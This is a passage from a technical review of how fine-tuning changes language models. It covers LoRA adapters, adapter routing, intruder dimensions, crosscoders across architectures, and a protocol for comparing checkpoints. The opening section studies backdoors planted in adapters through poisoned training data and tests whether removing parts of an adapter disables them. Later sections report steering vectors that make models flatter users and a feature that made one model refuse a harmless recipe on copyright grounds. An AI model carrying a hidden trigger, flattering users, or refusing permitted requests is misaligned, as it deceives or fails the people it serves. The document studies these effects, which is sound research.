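| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% |

Removing a random set of the same size is an essential control. The backdoor still worked after this removal in most TopKLoRA adapters. It stopped working in most LoRA adapters, so for those, passing the two tests showed little about which routes mattered. Another useful check is whether removing the backdoor damages other abilities. In Gemma's nine-layer adapters, instruction-following stayed almost intact with TopKLoRA (a median retention score of 0.98, where 1 means no loss), compared with a score of 0.28 for LoRA.

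Masiak and colleagues' own point about M weakens their conclusion that ordinary LoRA spreads the backdoor over a large part of the adapter. Suppose the backdoor depends on one direction in the 64-dimensional space of Ax. Removing a single row of A disables the backdoor if that row coincides with the direction, but hardly affects it if M has mixed the direction equally into all 64 rows. In the second case the backdoor looks distributed, even though the two adapters compute exactly the same thing. A fairer test for LoRA would search over directions instead of rows.

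They also tested the method on backdoors whose location they knew because they had let the poisoned examples train only a designated group of routes. Removing the whole group always removed the backdoor. Keeping only that group reproduced the backdoor in 2 of 11 models, even though keeping a smaller set within it was sufficient in all 11. Some routes in the group suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing, so a set can fail the sufficiency test even though it contains a complete route.

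Convincing evidence of a separate route for an ordinary task such as summarization would require the same controls and a test on at least one other task. Removing the route should damage summaries much more than translations, and more than removing random routes of equal strength would. The backdoor experiments were easier because a fixed tag perfectly separates the two kinds of prompt.

### Choosing an adapter from a pool

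Instead of relying on dot products inside one adapter, some systems keep many adapters and use a separate program to choose among them. In LoRAuter, which Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, the program first finds the best adapter for each of a set of known tasks, using a few labelled examples. It also averages the text embeddings of some example queries to get one vector per task. When a new query arrives, it finds the tasks with the most similar vectors and mixes their adapters:

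$$h=W_0x+\sum_i w_i\,B_iA_i\,x$$

The weights w_i add up to 1 and are larger for more similar tasks. For the question about train times, a router would give the medical adapter a weight of zero or leave it out. The adapter would then have no effect on that question, whatever the value of a·x.

Dhasade and colleagues tested 48 adapters for Llama 2 models, each trained on one task. When the pool included an adapter for the query's task, the mixture of adapters reached 101.2% of that adapter's performance alone. On tasks with no matching adapter, it beat the best earlier method by 5.2 points. These results show that the router chooses adapters well. They don't show that each adapter contains only what its own task needs, because adapters for other tasks should then be of little use on a new one.

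In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) separated what adapters share from what is specific to each. They trained 150 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and questions about it. With the article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% as much improvement as the article's own adapter. When the model had to fill in missing facts without the article, that figure fell to 2%, indistinguishable from zero. Every adapter had learned much the same skill of extracting answers from a text, along with some facts from its own article.

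This limits how useful selecting an existing adapter can be. For 30 articles whose own adapters were not in the pool, Pulici and colleagues picked the adapter whose weights were most similar to those of the article's own adapter. The chosen adapter came from the right subject area in 26 cases, against about 5 expected by chance. Recall of the article's facts was 0.435 with the chosen adapter, 0.415 with random adapters and 0.507 with the article's own adapter. Thirty articles are too few to rule out a real advantage for the similar adapters, but the results give no evidence that an adapter trained on a related article supplies the missing facts.

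### Common directions for hundreds of adapters

The weights of these 150 adapters seem at first to show almost complete separation. The average cosine between two updates was 0.0066. But LoRA produces tiny cosines even when two adapters learn the same thing. Early in training, A has hardly moved, and the update is approximately

$$\Delta W\approx-\eta s^{2}\,G\,A^{\top}A$$

where G is the sum of the gradients that full fine-tuning would use. The product AᵀA keeps only the part of G that falls within r random input directions. Two adapters with different random starts keep different parts, and the expected cosine between their updates is about r divided by the number of inputs. For a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs, that is 0.002. Pulici and colleagues calculate an average of 0.0018 over all the matrices, so the adapters they trained were more alike than this reference, by a factor of nearly four.

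The reference value applies only while A stays close to its starting point. In vision models, *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained on the same task with different random seeds. A low cosine between adapters for two tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has also trained two adapters on each task with different seeds.

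A different approach looks for directions that many adapters have in common. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 tasks, then approximated each one as

$$B_iA_i\approx U\,\Sigma_i\,V^{\top}$$

Here all the adapters share the read directions in V and the write directions in U, and only the small matrix Σ_i is specific to task i. For 100 adapters, the paper recommends about 57 directions on each side, while an exact description would normally need 1,600. The compressed adapters kept at least 99% of the originals' performance as long as the reconstruction error was below 60%. Compressing random matrices of the same kind produced much larger errors, so the adapters do share structure.

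With more than about 100 adapters, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues had to sort them into clusters, each with its own shared U and V, to keep performance high. It is unclear why performance stays high despite the large error. The tasks may need only the common directions, or the scores may mostly reflect a general skill that compression preserves, like the reading skill in the Wikipedia adapters.

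Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed 500 Mistral-7B adapters and found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions per layer. Adapters rebuilt from these directions worked well, even on tasks not used to choose them, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. But the 500 adapters come from the collection by Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence. The adapters also share a base model, a training recipe and a family of tasks. If they also started from the same random A, they would share some read directions for that reason alone. Repeating the analysis on adapters with different random starts would test this.

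Common directions don't rule out task-specific routes. Suppose two adapters both have two read directions and two write directions, with

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Two adapters can have the same read and write directions but connect them differently. If one connects each read direction to the write direction with the same number and the other connects them crosswise, the cosine between their updates is 0, and the same input produces different outputs. Researchers would therefore call the adapters shared if they compared directions but separate if they compared cosines. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues found some evidence that tasks stay separate in this way. When they compressed adapters for different tasks together, an adapter did not get better at the other adapter's task.

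Adapters can also resemble each other without resembling the base model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports an angle of about 74 degrees (a cosine of 0.28) between adapter features and base-model features. The angle was about the same at every rank, although higher ranks activated more features. A sparse dictionary trained on the base model also failed to reconstruct what the adapters contributed. This suggests that auditors who use only base-model dictionaries could miss part of an adapter's effect. As with the refusal direction, though, the base model's later layers may still respond to the new features despite the low cosine.

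### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a related difference in the weights. They compared the singular vectors of each matrix, the directions of its routes, before and after tuning. A singular vector u of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i\,\lvert\cos(u,u_i^{0})\rvert<\varepsilon$$

where the u_i⁰ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold. In a square matrix, the original vectors span the whole space, so it may seem impossible to differ from all of them. But a vector that mixes 4,096 of them equally has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

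LoRA tends to produce strong intruder dimensions because it concentrates the update in a few routes. If an update with a squared size of 100 consists of a single route, that route has a strength of 10, which may put it among the strongest in the matrix. If the same squared size is spread equally over 4,096 routes, each has a strength of 0.16. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions in each matrix of LLaMA2-7B. They found some in adapters with ranks up to at least 256, but none at a rank of 2,048 in a version tuned on mathematics, and almost none after full fine-tuning.

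The number of intruder dimensions also depends on the training settings. They appeared at every rank when α was fixed at 8, but there were fewer with the common choice of α = 2r, which gives a scale of 2. Higher learning rates produced more of them.

Intruder dimensions are also linked to forgetting, the loss of abilities from pretraining. In RoBERTa, a small older language model, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with prediction error on pretraining text. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. The number of intruder dimensions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it caused more.

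Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, reducing them to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

This result suggests that a new direction in the weights, such as an intruder dimension, is weak evidence of a separate task-specific route. Weakening the intruder dimension affected ordinary text but did little damage to the new task. If the direction mainly served that task, the task should have suffered and ordinary text should have been unaffected. Much of the direction's strength apparently acts on ordinary text, where a·x isn't close to zero, and the task needs only a fraction of that strength.

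Rank may also affect which abilities degrade. Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions and tested it on 57 subjects. When adapter capacity, which depends on rank, was below a threshold, forgetting was uniform across subjects. Above the threshold, forgetting depended on how close a subject was to the training material. Low-capacity adapters may therefore be less able to limit their effects to particular kinds of input.

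The damage can accumulate when developers train a model on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low adapter ranks.

Keeping the tasks' directions apart doesn't necessarily prevent this. Even if two tasks' rank-one adapters have perpendicular read directions a₁ and a₂, an activation with components along both activates both routes. In another study of sequential training, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), forgetting was greater when the tasks' gradients lay in more separate directions, perhaps because more diverse tasks are easier to forget.

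### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Much of the reported performance gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the settings used, so researchers can't simply treat these internal differences as signs of incomplete training. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that LoRA is much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. With suitable settings, standard LoRA matched or beat most of the variants meant to improve on it.

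Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, ran a tightly controlled comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained two 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate. The gap closed for one of the models, an encoder, when they chose both learning rates by the same search. Training LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4.0 points, which also closed the gap, but a sentence of the same length without relevant content did not help. The task was narrow and the models were small, so LoRA may still fall behind when there is more to learn. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics produced updates with 10 to 100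 times the rank of a typical adapter.

Models can reach similar accuracy with different internal changes. The RoBERTa models that Shuttleworth and colleagues compared were about equally accurate on their tasks but differed in intruder dimensions and forgetting. An adapter's rank limit also partly determines what a researcher will find. A rank-one adapter can use only one read direction per matrix, so finding a single direction doesn't show that full fine-tuning would have concentrated the behaviour in the same way. Full fine-tuning can also connect input directions that the original matrix ignored, but it can spread those connections over thousands of weak routes.

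LoRA and full fine-tuning sometimes give similar results. In experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the LoRA and fully tuned arithmetic models were almost equally accurate, even when restricted to the base model's original circuit. The choice of method may matter little for whole attention heads because they are such a coarse unit. Results about individual directions, or about layer-by-layer CKA as in the Flan study, need more caution.

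A researcher could use Ward and colleagues' reasoning model to test directly whether the rank-one adapter is a good guide to full fine-tuning. They would take the fully tuned version, keep only the strongest route of the update to each matrix, and measure how much of the reasoning gain remains. If it were close to the 73% to 90% that the adapter achieved, and the routes read and wrote similar directions to the adapter's, the adapter would be a good guide. If most of the gain disappeared, full fine-tuning must have relied on weaker routes as well, and the adapter would have reached similar scores in a different way.

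## Comparing checkpoints whose tokenizer or architecture differs

Most comparisons so far pair a base model with its own tuned version, so both models split text the same way and store activations in the same coordinates. Unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B differ in both respects, and some tuned models differ slightly from their base model in tokenizer or architecture. To compare such models, a researcher has to work out which activations correspond and how to translate between the two sets of coordinates.

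### One word, two sets of tokens

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. In an example from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), one model has a single token for "1989" and another splits it into "198" and "9". In a short sentence, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | The | protests | of | 1989 | ended | |
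| Second model | The | protests | of | 198 | 9 | ended |

Comparing activations by position would pair "ended" with "9" and mismatch every later token too. The two models would look different even if they represented each word identically.

A study that needs only one activation per text can avoid most of this problem by using the last token, because both models have processed the whole text at that point. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) does this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A study of individual words has to match smaller pieces of text between the models.

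The simplest rule is to keep only tokens that cover exactly the same characters in both models. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* to compare the output probabilities of student and teacher models. Each pair's vocabularies shared only 39% to 65% of their entries, but 86% to 97% of the students' tokens had an exact match. The pair with the least vocabulary overlap had the most matches, because most entries that differ between vocabularies rarely occur in text.

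However, the rule discards "1989" altogether. This did no harm in training: when Hou and colleagues added a loss for the unmatched pieces, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points in all 18 settings. But a study of how two models represent dates or unusual names could lose the words it is meant to examine.

A second approach averages or sums over all the tokens in the same stretch of text. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) cuts text into the shortest segments whose boundaries don't fall inside a token of either model, then sums the attention values within each segment. Matching segments by character position alone can fail because some tokenizers attach a space to the neighbouring word and some merge characters differently depending on context, according to *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026).

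Averaging has a less obvious problem. The activations in a layer usually share a large common component. Averaging over tokens preserves this component but cancels part of what distinguishes the tokens, so averages over more tokens look more alike. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected cosine between the averages of two unrelated texts with m and n tokens:

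$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}$$

Here ρ is the squared size of the part that varies between tokens, divided by the squared size of the common component. In their test with random vectors, ρ is about 41. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each have an expected cosine of 0.71, or 0.55 if one has 30 tokens. A tokenizer that splits text into more tokens therefore raises the cosine even if what the model represents doesn't change.

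Mitra and Kumar found the same effect in five language models when they compared texts in different human or programming languages. The ratio of the texts' lengths explained 23% to 79% of the variation in the cosine similarity between averaged activations, but at most 5% of the variation in CKA at matched tokens. Other studies, including *DEPART* (2026) and *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), compute CKA on averaged activations. CKA subtracts the mean, which removes the common component, but averages over short texts still vary more than averages over long ones and so influence the score more.

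Special tokens can distort an average even more. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity close to 1 until the study excluded the first position from the average, which one huge activation there had dominated.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use a third approach, matching windows of tokens that contain the same text. Their algorithm reads both token sequences from the start, skipping special tokens and white space, and compares the text of the next token in each. If the texts differ, it adds a token to whichever window has the shorter text, repeating this until they match. For example, if one model has the single token "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9", the algorithm extends the second window to include "9". It then keeps each model's activation at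 the last token of its window, here "1989" and "9", and continues from the next token.

In a test on 1,000 texts, the algorithm fully aligned 992 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model tuned by DeepSeek. Most failures were chats with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji. After a failure, the algorithm drops the rest of the text, so it loses more of some kinds of chat than of ordinary prose.

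Using the last token of a window assumes that its activation represents the whole word. In tests with artificially split words, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the last piece's activation came closest to the whole word's vector in the middle layers. Matching windows is therefore safer there than in early layers, where the activation at "9" may still mostly represent the digit. But the middle layers don't always remove the effect of tokenization. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the spacing in computer code so that it split into different tokens. For some of these changes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations for the original and altered code remained dissimilar in the middle layers.

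None of these methods can show how much of a remaining difference the tokenizer caused during training. That requires models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as those in *TokSuite* (2025). *TokSuite* also gives each shared token the same starting vector in every model whose vocabulary includes it.

### Smaller changes within one family

Code Llama 7B combines several changes that can complicate a comparison within one model family. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 500 billion more tokens, mostly code. It also added special tokens for filling gaps in code, which required a larger table of token vectors. To handle longer files, it changed how the model encodes position. After these changes, Meta tuned the model on instructions to produce Code Llama 7B Instruct.

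Comparing Llama 2 7B with Code Llama 7B Instruct would attribute the effects of training on 500 billion tokens of code to instruction tuning. The right baseline is Code Llama 7B, which Meta also released.

The added tokens are easy to handle. The base model has no vectors for them, so the comparison should use text without them, and the researcher can study their effect separately in the tuned model. When she compares the tables of token vectors, she should match rows by token and leave out the new ones. She should also drop the new tokens from the output probabilities and rescale the rest to sum to 1, because KL divergence has no finite value if one model gives probability to a token the other lacks. A larger table doesn't always mean new tokens, since developers sometimes add unused rows to reach a size that suits their hardware.

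The change in position encoding is easier to miss because it is a setting rather than a trained weight. Llama models rotate pairs of coordinates inside each attention head by an angle that grows with a token's position. Meta raised a constant called the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which makes most pairs rotate more slowly. For a pair in the middle of the range, the rotations of two tokens 100 positions apart differed by about 57 degrees before the change and differ by about 6 degrees after it. Attention would therefore change even if every weight stayed the same. Running the original model with the new setting and no further training, as a control, separates the immediate effect of the setting from what the model learned afterwards.

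Distillation makes it harder to say where a feature came from. To make DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek trained Qwen's 8-billion-parameter base model on reasoning generated by its much larger R1 model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in this model for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, and a similar one in Qwen3-8B. The feature could come from Qwen's pretraining or from DeepSeek's reasoning data, and they make no claim about its origin.

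A crosscoder trained on activations from the base model, the distilled model and the teacher could help identify features learned from the teacher. Good candidates would be features that the teacher and the distilled model share but the base model lacks. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses crosscoders for several models and calculates each model's share of the total length of a feature's vectors. However, some distillation methods train the student's activations to match the teacher's directly, through a learned map, as *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes. Similar activations are then partly a result of the training loss, and provide little evidence about whether the models would have developed the same features without it.

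### Linear maps between models

Once the tokens match, a researcher can learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained maps in both directions at once by minimizing

$$\lVert T_{A\to B}(h_A)-h_B\rVert^2+\lVert T_{B\to A}(h_B)-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\,(\text{round-trip error})$$

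where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token, and the round-trip error measures how far an activation ends up from its original value after going through both maps. To choose which layers to connect, they looked for the layer of one model whose activations correlated best with a given layer of the other.

They tested the maps by passing activations from one model into the later layers of the other. When Gemma 2 9B's later layers received mapped activations from Gemma 2 2B, the combination could still predict text, but less well than either model alone. Its next-token loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model. These two models share a tokenizer and a developer, so maps between unrelated models may well perform worse.

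A map has to move probes and steering vectors differently. Suppose model B stores the same two coordinates as model A but multiplies the second by 10. Adding the steering vector (1, 1) in A then corresponds to adding (1, 10) in B. A probe that adds A's two coordinates together has weights (1, 1), and to get the same score in B, it needs weights (1, 0.1). The two results have a cosine of only 0.2, although both started as (1, 1). In general, if M is the matrix of a linear map, then

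$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

for a steering vector δ and a probe w. The map's constant term drops out of both formulas, because it cancels when calculating a displacement and only shifts a probe's score.

Sadeghi and Becker applied these rules to truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, fitting the maps on neutral text. Probes transferred from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own vector, though the two percentages measure different things. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on text about the two concepts, so some of the loss in steering may come from a poor map.

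A learned map between a base model and its tuned version can hide the change a researcher is looking for. In the earlier worked example, where every activation rotated by 90 degrees, a linear map would undo the rotation exactly and make the two checkpoints appear identical. It therefore makes sense to compare such models without a map first. If adding a map then improves the match, the size of the improvement indicates how far tuning moved the coordinates.

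### Crosscoders between different architectures

A crosscoder can learn a common dictionary for models with different coordinates because it gives each feature a separate vector for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply the method to language models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with the distilled DeepSeek model. For each pair, they trained a crosscoder on 100 million matched activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

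Before training, they scaled the activations so that both models contributed about equally. They also excluded any activation more than twice as long as the typical one in its batch. The exclusion mattered most for Qwen, which had some activations ten times the typical length, especially at the first token.

Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary's 131,072 features in advance. They reserved 5% for Qwen and 5% for Llama, and the two models shared the other 90%. A feature reserved for Qwen has no vector for Llama, so it can reduce only Qwen's reconstruction error.

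To check that the shared features really connected the two models, they used them to transfer steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They took a vector that makes Llama flatter the user and found the ten shared features whose Llama vectors pointed most nearly the same way. The transferred vector is a weighted average of the same features' Qwen vectors:

$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i c_i},\qquad c_i=\cos\big(d_i^{\text{Llama}},v^{\text{Llama}}\big)$$

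They then rescaled the result to the original vector's length. Adding it made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did. The highest cosine between the vector and any single feature was 0.38, so no feature could have produced this effect by copying the vector.

Some of the features reserved for one model reflected clear political differences. Strengthening one of Qwen's features moved the model's answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square towards the Chinese government's position, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. One of Llama's features made the model assert American superiority. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

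#### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

The crosscoder's design forces some features to be exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed an independent test of whether those features were really exclusive. They used the method of Chen and colleagues to train linear maps between the models and applied the maps to each feature's vector. They then steered one model with the original vector and the other with the mapped one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The political and copyright features all scored 5, the maximum.

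A high score means that the mapped vector didn't have the same effect. That could happen because the other model has no such direction or because the map is poor. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering for truthfulness and sentiment sometimes lost more than half its effect in transfer, although every model represents both concepts. A map trained on general text might do even worse for a rare subject like the political status of Hong Kong.

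The formula for the score also adds the map's constant term to each feature's vector, although that term should cancel for a steering vector. If the code does the same, every mapped vector contains an irrelevant component that could make shared features look exclusive to one model. A good control would be to score features that both models are known to use, such as one for French text, and check that they get low scores.

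Even when a feature really is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the related knowledge. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may know the Chinese government's position without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

#### The cost in false positives

They measured false positives with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The divided dictionary found more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when it had fewer features than concepts, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this a reasonable tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

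The trade-off is less attractive for studying what tuning adds. Reserving 5% of the features for each model creates about 13,100 exclusive features however many real differences exist, so their number doesn't measure how much the models differ. Most of the exclusive features in the real models didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that their method can struggle with base and tuned versions of one model. Preliminary experiments on such pairs produced mirror features, nearly identical features that appear in both exclusive groups. With so few real differences to capture, the reserved features may have represented shared concepts instead.

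Later work hasn't settled whether dividing the dictionary helps in such cases. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) measured how much features meant to improve one model's use of tools also improved another's. This unwanted gain averaged 6.1 percentage points with divided dictionaries and 8.9 with ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

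Ordinary crosscoders may make the opposite error when two models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and concluded that ordinary crosscoders overestimate how much the two models share. A sensible check is to train both kinds and trust mainly the features that are exclusive to one model in both crosscoders.

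#### One dictionary for many models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. They then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only the parts that translate between a model's activations and the dictionary's features. One of the new models was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose base version was among the original four. The shared dictionary explained as much of the variance in its activations as a dictionary trained only for that model (a ratio of 1.006).

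This is further evidence that most of a tuned model's activity fits features from base models. As with the earlier dictionary results, though, a rare new feature would hardly affect the ratio. Ognev and colleagues also trained a new translation into and out of the dictionary, so tuning could have moved every feature to a new direction without lowering the score.

### A protocol for comparing a base and a tuned model

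The following steps are for the most common case, where a researcher wants to know what tuning changed inside a model. Each step prevents a particular error.

1. Confirm the lineage. Model names can be misleading, and measuring from the wrong checkpoint attributes earlier training to the stage under study, as probably happened with Qwen3-14B in the work on weight updates. Comparing the weights is a quick check, because an unexpectedly large update suggests the wrong starting point. If the weights aren't available, outputs can give some indication. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees from the way models continue the same texts. When their tokenizers differ, it compares the first four characters, so that "Biden" counts as the same answer whether a model writes it as one token or two.

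2. Feed both models identical token numbers. The researcher should convert each text to tokens once and give both models the result, instead of giving each model's software the same text. Otherwise, one tokenizer may add a beginning-of-text token that the other omits, which shifts every position. She should also check that the base model has a trained vector for every token in the input.

3. Run both models in both prompt formats, plain text and the chat template. This prevents her from mistaking an effect of the template for an effect of the weights.

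4. Report template tokens separately from the words of the message. Otherwise, a single figure for all tokens could suggest that tuning changed how the model represents the whole message when it changed only the template tokens.

5. Match layers and scale. Within one family, the same layer number is usually the right choice. For different architectures, Sadeghi and Becker used layers at about the same relative depth. In their three models, typical activations had lengths of about 10, 40 and 40,000, so adding a vector of length 5 would be a strong intervention in one and have no visible effect in another. Expressing the vector as a fraction of the typical length helps, but Gemma still reacted far more strongly than the others to the same fraction. They therefore compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by a fixed small amount.

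6. Measure the noise floor by repeating the tuning with different random seeds. Without it, she could report ordinary variation between runs as an effect of the method. The analysis needs repeating too if it involves training. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five divided crosscoders with different seeds or different shares of exclusive features. All five found Qwen's general feature for the government's position, but only two or three found the more specific ones, such as the feature for Hong Kong. Averages can conceal this kind of instability. In the work by Ognev and colleagues, the share of variance explained differed by no more than 0.003 between three seeds.

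7. Add a control tuned on neutral data. It should start from the same base model and use the same template, number of examples and learning rate, but without the behaviour under study. To find out what refusal training adds, for instance, the control could learn from ordinary conversations that contain no harmful requests. A change that also appears in the control comes from chat training in general. The experiment in which about 200 ordinary chat examples made Llama-3.1-8B follow misleading cues shows how much such a control can reveal.

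8. Compare successive stages. The OLMo and Tülu releases include checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so a researcher can find out when a change appeared. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could credit reinforcement learning with something that SFT did, or miss a change that a later stage reversed. The stage-wise dictionaries described earlier can follow each feature, but *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) notes that they work only if the architecture and vocabulary stay the same and tuning doesn't rotate the whole space of activations.

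9. Finish with a causal test. Patching or steering can show whether the model uses the representation that changed, which similarity scores and probes can't. The choice of direction matters here. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for a probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the simple difference between the two averages. A weak result with a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the property.

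The causal test needs a random direction as a control, at a strength that disturbs neutral text as much as the tested direction does. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer, the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Without this control, nearly a third of the effect in Qwen would have been wrongly attributed to the specific direction tested.
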